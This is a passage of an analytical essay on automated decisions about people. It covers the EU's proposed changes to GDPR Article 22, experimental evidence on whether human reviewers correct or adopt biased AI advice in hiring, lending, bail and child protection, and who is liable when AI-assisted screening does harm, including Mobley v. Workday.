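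The contract clause would probably matter more. For example, a small lender that receives 30 applications a week could easily have an employee read them, so today it would struggle to argue that automation is necessary for its loan contracts. Under the Commission's version, it would no longer count against the lender that an employee could do the job. EDRi fears that automated decisions would become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention would become a formality.

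Someone who wants the better decision-maker to decide might welcome this, because a person who *could* have made the decision might have made it badly. But the clause would also help a company whose software makes worse decisions than its staff. Like the British law, it makes automation easier without requiring evidence that automation improves the decision.

The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, first dropped the changes to Article 22. EDRi welcomed this in March in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). However, the next compromise, explained in the Council's April note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but put the looser test of necessity in a recital, a part of an EU law's preamble that guides its interpretation. The Council's draft of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), contains the same recital. So the governments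 rejected the move from prohibition to permission but did not fully reject the change to the contract exception.

Supporters of reform were also unhappy. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council's version of the package "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. This seems fair for Article 22. A regulator has to take account of a recital, but it binds the regulator less firmly than the article would.

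EDRi warns that another part of the Commission's package would let companies refuse, delay or charge for personal data requests they consider abusive, and so weaken a means of uncovering discrimination. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used personal data requests to defend their rights. The argument that software is easier to audit than a person depends on people being able to obtain this data.

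The Omnibus is not yet law. *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the trade association AAVIT, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time in June, which postponed the Council's agreement. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the governments settled their position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White highlights the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies in the agreed text, but not Article 22.

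The European Parliament still has to agree its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled many amendments, including over 1,000 on data protection and electronic privacy that the privacy group noyb analysed for its *Ranking*. Parliament and the Council can start negotiating a final text only once Parliament has a position, and the existing Article 22 continues to apply until they adopt that text.

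## Whether human reviewers correct a machine's errors

The four views on control disagree about values and about the factual question of whether people who check software can catch its mistakes without overturning too many of its correct decisions.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose that software gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of these errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The final share of errors is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so review helps only if

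*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 30 and leaves 70. If the same reviewer also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, that adds 45 errors, for a total of 115, compared with 100 without review. Overturning only 2% of the correct decisions would add 18 errors, for a total of 88.

Review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer was right in 30 of 75 overrides in the first example and in 30 of 48 in the second. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers do more good than harm can therefore start by checking a sample of their overrides, which is much less work than checking every decision.

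Better software makes review harder to justify, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. To help, a reviewer must be more likely to overturn a wrong output than a correct one by at least this factor:

| Software's error rate | Minimum ratio of *d* to *f* |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

The better of the two reviewers above has a ratio of 15. This reviewer reduces errors when the software is wrong in 10% of cases, but increases them when it is wrong in 5%. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, this reviewer would raise the number of errors in 1,000 cases from 10 to about 27.

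Reviewers may also perform worse as the software improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but they did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was higher quality.

Automation bias lowers *d*, since a reviewer who accepts everything catches no errors. Algorithm aversion raises *f*. A reviewer who overrides at random overturns right and wrong outputs at the same rate, which helps only if the software is wrong more than half the time. Reviewers can also do worse than random. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, reports that people monitoring recommendations in a study by Sele and Chugunova were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones.

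If a reviewer overrides the software at every disagreement, the final error rate is the reviewer's own, so this makes sense only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software. Where the software is more accurate, reviewers have to recognise the cases in which they know something its output does not reflect.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but the law need not. Suppose the 1,000 cases are dismissals, and the worse reviewer prevents 30 unjust dismissals but also reinstates 45 people whom the employer had good reason to dismiss. If an unjust dismissal is three times as bad as an undeserved reinstatement, the review is worth having, because the harm it prevents (30 × 3 = 90) is greater than the harm it causes (45).

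It also assumes that there is a right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* points out that college admissions weigh several criteria that nobody can reduce to one scale, so it examines only whether a different score changes the decision on the same applicant. Oversight still needs some test of results. The EDPS calls it effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". If accuracy is the outcome that matters, a reviewer who raises the number of errors from 100 to 115 fails that test, however conscientious they are.

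### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. These people had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also played a game in which a lender gave them 100 units, an investment turned these into 300, and they decided how much to pay back. The two tasks measured how well each applicant worked and how generously each repaid a lender.

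They then trained software to predict this from personal characteristics. The "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The HR professionals chose whom to hire to do sums, and the bankers chose whom to give a loan. Of these participants, 460 decided without software, 474 saw the fair system's grades, and 477 saw the generic system's. The researchers told the last two groups which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

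The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, but they did not follow either very often. Even when the software preferred one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), reports that bankers with the generic system got back 109.8 units on average for every 100 they lent, and would have got 119.8 by following its advice. Bankers without software got 109.1, which was not significantly better than choosing at random. In HR, the applicants the professionals chose completed 59.9 sums on average, against 64.8 for those the generic system recommended.

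Without software, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic system, it turned into a preference for men, and Italians were also disadvantaged. The shift against Italians is a firmer result than the gender reversal, which was clearest among male professionals. The full report is more cautious about gender and describes the software's grades for gender as only marginally influential.

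Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion, not automation bias, even though their choices moved towards biased advice. Both can hold because people can reject most of a system's advice, and lose nearly all the benefit of its accuracy, while still adopting some of its bias. Suppose that a manager without software picks the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If software then recommends the man every time, and the manager follows it in ten pairs and ignores it in the other 90, the manager picks the woman in about 47 pairs. Someone who followed the software in ten pairs and tossed a coin in the rest would agree with it 55% of the time, the same figure as in the experiment.

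Professionals who said beforehand that they preferred a certain nationality or gender acted on that preference about as much with software, even the fair system, as without it. This is why the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warns that human oversight may not only fail to prevent discrimination but also perpetuate it.

The professionals also did not notice much of this. Despite the warning, those with the generic system rated it as no less fair than the others rated the fair one. The professionals' own accounts of how much they had relied on the software did not predict how often they followed it. An employer will therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers whether a system influences them.

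Reviewers in the experiment had a financial reason to follow discriminatory advice, because they earned more by picking strong performers and the generic system was the more accurate of the two. This may be realistic, as the 13 participants interviewed tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The task was also harder because the professionals saw only the characteristics that the software used, and nobody told them how their choices had turned out. They asked for such feedback and for guidance on when to override the software.

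### Racially biased advice on CVs

People followed the software much more closely in a University of Washington experiment. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited US participants from an online panel, few of whom had much hiring experience. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 decisions.

Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. All the candidates had men's names. The researchers had matched the four qualified CVs for quality, so anyone who consistently chose two white candidates and one other was responding to something besides merit.

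Participants made their first choice without AI. They then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs.

Participants did not significantly favour white or non-white candidates when they received no recommendations or neutral ones, but their choices closely followed biased recommendations. For high-status jobs, when 74% of moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates, participants chose a white majority 75% of the time. That figure was 90% when the software recommended only white candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even participants who thought the advice was poor were influenced when the software favoured non-white candidates for these jobs.

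None of the participants' individual choices was an error, because the candidates were equally qualified and the employer lost nothing by taking the recommended two. The discrimination was in the pattern of recommendations, and a participant who saw only three sets, each with a different level of bias, had almost no chance to detect it. An overseer with a thousand shortlists could have found it in an afternoon. For this kind of fault, the experiment suggests that supervising the system works better than reviewing its outputs one at a time.

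The equal qualifications probably also explain much of the gap between 90% in this study and 55% in the European one. Participants in this study had four minutes, no stake in who got the job and no reason to prefer one good CV to another, so a recommendation gave them a convenient way to choose. The European professionals had money at stake and had just stated their own preferences.

Before they saw the CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas, in this case race with social status. Taking it first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers could include such tests in training.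 It also quotes Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, as saying, "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI".

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better with real vacancies. For each vacancy, they search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 20 suitable people. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or skip. Kaya and Bogers compared the results for 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

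The ratio here is women's chance of being contacted divided by men's, so 1 means parity. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the software's list and searched by themselves, and 0.854 when they looked at the list first and then searched. Recruiters in this last group came closer to parity than the software even when choosing from its list (0.791), and closer still among the people they found afterwards (0.876).

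Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the study was not a randomised experiment. The software's own top recommendations were slightly closer to parity for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.710) than overall. The choice of vacancies may therefore account for some of the recruiters' advantage, but it cannot explain why they improved on the list itself.

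The ratio also leaves out how suitable the candidates were, and Jobindex does not know who got the job. A recruiter could raise the ratio by contacting unsuitable women. There is no evidence that this happened, but the figures do not show whether these recruiters corrected errors in the formula's sense.

It is unclear why the recruiters did better. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from them, and the researchers inferred many candidates' gender from first names that the recruiters could not see. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers suggest that recruiters may aim for a varied list, perhaps without realising it. They also suspect that the software learned biases from the time when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the recruiters may have done better partly because they could no longer see that information.

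### Better than people, worse than the machine

In 2019, Green and Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave, with or without a risk score. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, those who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but clearly worse than the algorithm alone. The score reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but its effect among high-risk defendants differed by race.

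Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, found the same ordering. They showed people eight short biographies and asked them, for example, to pick out the four surgeons from among other physicians. People alone found 61% of the surgeons, a neural network found 89%, and people advised by that network found 68%. A simpler model found 82%, but people advised by it found 74%, more than those advised by the neural network. People given random advice still found 61%, so they were not simply accepting any advice they saw. Some models reduced gender bias in the joint decisions and others increased it.

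*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (*g* = −0.23). Working together helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the same team's automated version of its earlier analysis, and it covers generative AI. As of October 2026, it includes 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison. The studies also vary greatly and go well beyond decisions about people. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked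 only 30 papers at each stage. But the new analysis shares almost no studies with the old one, so their agreement is more convincing.

Both comparisons are correct, and which one matters depends on how an organisation makes decisions now. A welfare office that relies on caseworkers can expect better decisions, on average, if it buys software to advise them. But if the office already has software that decides better than its caseworkers, and adds a reviewer to satisfy the law, it should expect more errors unless its reviewers are unusual in some way.

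Software is not always better than judges, though. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that varied whether a judge had a risk assessment's recommendations when deciding on cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues' model did better than New York's judges in simulations, but a court cannot assume from this that its own tool is better than its own judges.

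### Child protection workers

Some of the best evidence for human reviewers comes from child protection in the United States, where agencies must decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline staff who used a risk score that was sometimes wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In the formula's terms, *d* was greater than *f*. That is better than overriding at random, but if the score is usually right, *d* has to be many times greater than *f* for review to reduce errors overall.

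Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, also measured what happened to the children. In the county they studied, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss new reports. For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to take the child into foster care within two years. Teams did not have to use the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of these cases.

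Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. With the score, the teams also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so that result is less certain.

The teams did not choose which families to investigate by score alone. The score came from past records, so a high score could belong to a family whose problems the agency already knew well. Grimon and Mills conclude from the meeting notes that the score freed workers from searching through old files and let them concentrate on what had changed, such as who now lived in the home. The workers seem to have considered where another visit would make a difference, which the score did not predict. The benefits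 were greatest in complicated cases.

This trial shows that software can improve the decisions of good staff. It is less certain whether the staff also improved on the software, because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills considered such a group legally and practically impossible, so they estimated how the algorithm would have done. On those estimates, the teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally.

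### What the better reviewers had

The clearest difference is whether the reviewers had independent information. The child protection teams knew what the caller had just alleged, which the algorithm did not. The Danish recruiters could search the whole database. The European professionals had only the information the software had, so they could disagree with it but had little basis for knowing when it was wrong. *Man and machine* reports a similar finding about judges, some of whom did better than an algorithm. A model with additional information predicted these judges' decisions better and the weaker judges' decisions worse, which suggests that the better judges used that information well.

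Generative AI may deprive human reviewers of information that is independent of the machine. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters for *Resume-ing Control*. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI often helped to define the job, write the interview questions and summarise what the candidate said. A recruiter who reads an AI summary of an interview and then reviews an AI recommendation has little independent information. Some recruiters also described losing skills, a problem that seemed worst among junior staff. The findings rest on a small number of self-reports, and the study did not test whether the recruiters' decisions got worse.

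How reviewers use their time may matter more than how much of it they have. Four minutes is short for reviewing five CVs, and Jobindex's figures were nearer to parity the more closely recruiters had examined candidates. But child protection workers did well, although they also have only minutes to decide about a family. A team that discusses a new allegation gets more from five minutes than someone who rereads a form the software has already processed.

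Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong, but in many jobs they find out about only one kind of error. A loan officer who overrides the software's refusal will find out if the borrower defaults. If the officer wrongly refuses someone the software would have accepted, nobody finds out that this person would have repaid. Officers who hear only about the loans they should have refused may become too strict. None of these studies tested feedback separately, although the European professionals thought they needed it.

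Authority to override is not enough to ensure that reviewers correct errors. Everyone in the European and Washington experiments was free to ignore the software and still did badly, whereas the hotline staff resisted many wrong scores even though they needed permission. An employer that gives reviewers full authority but no new information makes it easier for them to overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

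The studies compared here differ in many ways. For instance, the child protection workers had colleagues to argue with, which Grimon and Mills think may have helped. Finding out which condition matters most would take an experiment that changes one at a time.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers can use a trial in which people make every decision to estimate how well software would have done alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for this, and *Triage Score* (2026) applies a related one to a randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool in Utah. The researchers in the Utah trial had all the information the judges had, including the written statements about each arrest, which makes it more plausible that nothing missing from the data influenced the judges' choices. But the result is still an estimate, because the software never decided a case alone.

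A better test would let software actually decide some cases, and small consumer loans in the United Kingdom are a good candidate. Lenders there may already automate most refusals, and a wrong refusal of a small loan does limited harm. A lender could assign applications at random to one of three procedures:

- the software decides, and applicants can appeal;
- a loan officer sees the application and the score, and confirms or overrides the result;
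- a loan officer speaks to the applicant, records a judgement before seeing the score, and later learns how past decisions turned out.

Each officer should stay with one procedure, because an officer who switched could carry habits from one to the other. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses this problem and looks for trials in which some people repeatedly work with an algorithm while others repeatedly work without it. The trial should also last a year or more, because officers may be careful in the first week and bored by the tenth month.

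Under all three procedures, the lender would have to approve a small random share of the applications it meant to refuse, because otherwise it would never learn which refusals were mistakes. Some of these borrowers would default, so the loans should be small and the terms forgiving. The lender could then measure *e*, *d* and *f* directly, including separately for women and men or for different age groups.

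If loan officers who only check the score add errors while those who speak to applicants remove them, laws should require officers to speak to applicants, not just sign off on the decision. If both groups add errors, lenders would need a reason other than accuracy to keep a person involved. Either result would apply mainly to lending. Child protection workers may have much more information about a family than the software does, and a trial with loans would not show whether they use it well.

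## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision does harm

A person who reviews software's decisions but seldom catches its errors can still be blamed for them. Suppose a 54-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job she could do well. The employer screens applicants with another company's software, which has learned from past hiring to give lower scores to people with long careers, and she gets a low score. A recruiter with 300 rejections to confirm that afternoon confirms hers. Nobody meant to harm her, and the recruiter, the employer and the software company can each blame one of the others.

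### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. In his view, people can answer for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The engineer of an ordinary lift chose the rules it follows, but a learning system derives its rules from data and may go on changing them in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias thought it unjust to hold them responsible for behaviour they could not foresee. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

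Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four. In the bookkeeper's case, the gaps might look like this:

- *Culpability*: nobody did anything bad enough to deserve blame. The recruiter trusted the software, and its engineers did not know that it penalised long careers.
- *Moral accountability*: nobody she can speak to understands the decision well enough to explain it to her.
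- *Public accountability*: if the employer is a ministry, parliament and the press cannot get an explanation either.
- *Active responsibility*: before any of this happened, nobody thought it was their job to prevent it.

An institution can close one gap without closing the others. If an insurer compensates the bookkeeper, she still has no explanation, and the software keeps giving lower scores to people with long careers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to close all four gaps by designing systems for meaningful human control, including its tracing condition.

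The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

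The person in the crumple zone may really be at fault. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators later criticised its safety culture and its supervision of test drivers. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but that made the company's part in the death easier to overlook.

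### Whether the gap is real

Matthias's argument relies heavily on prediction, but a company can be responsible for an error without having foreseen that particular one. The maker of the screening software could not know that it would reject this bookkeeper, but could know that software trained on past hiring may disadvantage older people, and could test for it. Employers have long been liable for what their staff do at work, even though staff are also unpredictable.

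Some accountability gaps arise without machine learning. The flaw in Australia's Robodebt scheme was that it divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. Anyone could have checked this by hand, yet the country's anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone for prosecution.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), in a case against the software company Workday, contains an even clearer example. Judge Rita Lin imagined a vendor that deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The vendor is plainly to blame, but if discrimination law applied only to employers, it appeared to Lin that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers did not know what the tool did. This gap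 comes from the rules about who can be sued, and a court or legislature can close it.

Assigning duties in advance does not guarantee that someone will be to blame for a harm. Suppose the vendor tested its software properly, the employer monitored the results, the recruiter read the file, and the software still wronged the bookkeeper in a way that no reasonable test would have found. Somebody can owe her money and an explanation, but nobody deserves punishment. Danaher (2016) warns in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* that people who want a culprit may then punish the wrong person, so a responsibility gap could produce a crumple zone. But most people accept that some harm has no culprit, as when a careful surgeon loses a patient. The larger problem in the bookkeeper's case is that nobody had to test the software, keep the results or explain them, and a legislature could impose all of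 those duties before anyone applies.

### The recruiter or the employer

The recruiter was the last person who could have stopped the rejection, and people who know they will answer for a mistake have a reason to look for it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* describes a 2026 statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos. According to the panel, professionals may already be liable for using AI negligently, and also for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

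A doctor can usually put a tool aside and examine the patient, but a recruiter who has four hours for 300 rejections gets 48 seconds for each. Even with more time, the recruiter could not tell from a single file that the software marks down long careers. Blaming the recruiter would therefore do little to prevent the next such rejection. In *Miller v. Maxwell's*, a 1993 case that Lin discusses, a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not liable under the main American laws on employment discrimination. One reason was that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct its staff. That reasoning makes sense here, because only the employer can change the recruiter's workload.

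The case for holding the employer responsible is that it chose the software, saves money by using it and decided how fast the recruiter had to work. It is also the only company the bookkeeper knows she dealt with. If employers could avoid liability by buying software, they would have a reason not to ask how it works.

But the employer may be unable to see the fault. Suppose the software puts 30% of younger applicants through to an interview and 20% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 20 older applicants would expect four to get through instead of six, and that difference could easily be chance. The vendor might have 100,000 older applicants across all its customers, of whom about 20,000 get through instead of 30,000. If the bookkeeper can sue only the employer, the vendor faces little legal risk from her, even though it has the best evidence and can fix the software for everyone.

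### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit tests whether a rejected applicant can sue the vendor. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used Workday's screening platform, and that every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

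In January 2024 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed the plaintiff to amend it. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that the plaintiff's own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory.

Lin ruled on the amended complaint in July 2024. American laws against employment discrimination apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if an employer delegates a traditional part of its job to the vendor, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. Workday argued that it only sold software. Lin replied that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating a function to a person and to a program. Lin added that such a distinction would let employers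 hand over decisions about hiring, firing and pay to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse.

She also limited who counts as an employer's agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. The company whose email service delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, did take part in the choice by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

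Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency", because Mobley had found the jobs himself and Workday did not look for candidates. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because he had not shown that Workday intended to discriminate, and being aware of a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. His disparate impact claims, which do not require intent, survived. Lin compared his record of rejections to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified people like him.

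Chang (2026) describes the next rulings in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay for the Stanford Law Review's online edition. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, which allows other applicants to be notified and join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so this may be the largest collective action ever, though one person can account for a hundred applications, as Mobley did. In July 2025 Lin extended the action to AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired in 2024.

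In January 2026 Workday argued that the law on age discrimination lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. It also argued that courts no longer had to accept the federal employment regulator's view that applicants can sue, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court had ended the rule that judges defer to agencies on unclear statutes. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Judge Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March. She dismissed some claims under Californian law and one woman's disability claim, but HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs had until 27 March to correct them.

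They succeeded on both points in June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, quote Lin's conclusion that under California law an agent in Workday's position "is directly liable" for its own part in the employer's regulated activities. The plaintiffs therefore do not first have to prove that each of Workday's customers broke the law. Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer for using its tools on its own applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

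According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused in July to let Workday immediately appeal the age discrimination question. Law360 also reported on 1 June that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to hand it over. The plaintiffs may therefore have to find out without that data whether Workday's software disadvantages older applicants. This weakens one of the best reasons for suing the vendor, which is that it is well placed to know.

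These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. At the dismissal stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so Lin has not found that Workday's tools discriminated or that its customers delegated their decisions to it. She could still break up the collective action, for example if Workday's tools worked too differently from one employer to the next.

### Whether a vendor is really an agent

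Chang defends Lin's theory against the claim that it has lost its legal support. The employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in January 2025, and three months later the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. Chang replies that the theory never depended on the regulator. The statute uses the phrase "any agent" without defining "agent", and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that undefined terms of this kind keep their common-law meaning.

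At common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person under that person's control. Control is the difficult condition to meet here, because employers cannot inspect the rules inside Workday's software, let alone direct them. A vendor could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang answers that the *right* to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Workday's customers can switch off features, audit the results, override a rejection or cancel the contract. Similarly, a lawyer is a client's agent even though the client does not tell the lawyer how to argue.

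This is persuasive for a large employer with its own analysts. A small firm that cannot tell a good score from a bad one has the right to override the software but little basis for deciding when to do so. Chang's reading would make the vendor an agent in both cases, which is probably better for applicants, but "control" would then mean little more than the employer's ability to stop buying the software.

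For Chang, whether a vendor is an agent depends on how much weight its software has in the decision. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before anyone sees their files, but not if it only supplies a searchable database. If recruiters review the software's recommendations, the answer depends on whether they almost always follow them. Similarly, the credit agency's legal duties in SCHUFA depended on how banks used its scores. Vendors may find this unfair, but they can reduce the uncertainty by checking how often customers override their recommendations.

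Some vendors would not be liable as agents. Chang thinks that if an employer downloads a free model and builds its own screening tool, the model's publisher is nobody's agent and the employer alone is liable. In January 2026, applicants who sued another vendor, Eightfold, relied on consumer reporting laws instead. Chang connects their choice with the design of Eightfold's software, which makes recommendations for a recruiter to review and does not reject anyone by itself.

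The practical objection is that liability on this scale could cripple companies that sell software to thousands of employers. Chang points out that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced the same liability for decades and are still in business. Vendors and employers can also agree in their contracts who pays, and Workday already negotiates such clauses with its customers.

The contracts that Chang treats as the solution could also recreate the problem. A large vendor can require a small employer to reimburse it for any damages, which gives the vendor less reason to fix its software, although Colorado has barred some contracts of this kind. Chang also sees it as strong evidence for the theory that Judge Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers all arrived at it independently, but they were hardly independent. The regulators finished their definition of an agent, which explicitly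 covers automated decisions, after Lin's order, and the lawyers were writing for the judge who had issued that order.

### Passing liability to the user in Britain

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights makes the complaint about contracts and liability more forcefully. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concludes that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. The accompanying statement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that the UK laws that could apply to AI mostly do so at the point of use, and that regulators have no power to test systems before release.

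The committee recommends an AI Bill that would require everyone in the supply chain to take reasonable care to prevent human rights violations, with stricter duties for greater risks. Some high-risk systems would need approval before use. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee considers the EU's AI Act a useful starting point for these duties. Under such a law, if the bookkeeper's employer were British, the vendor would have had to check the software for age bias before selling it, and the employer would have had to check how it performed on its own applicants. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

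The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more satisfied with existing law, and concludes in a non-binding statement that it can resolve most disputes over AI. The statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. In the taskforce's view, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. But according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input.

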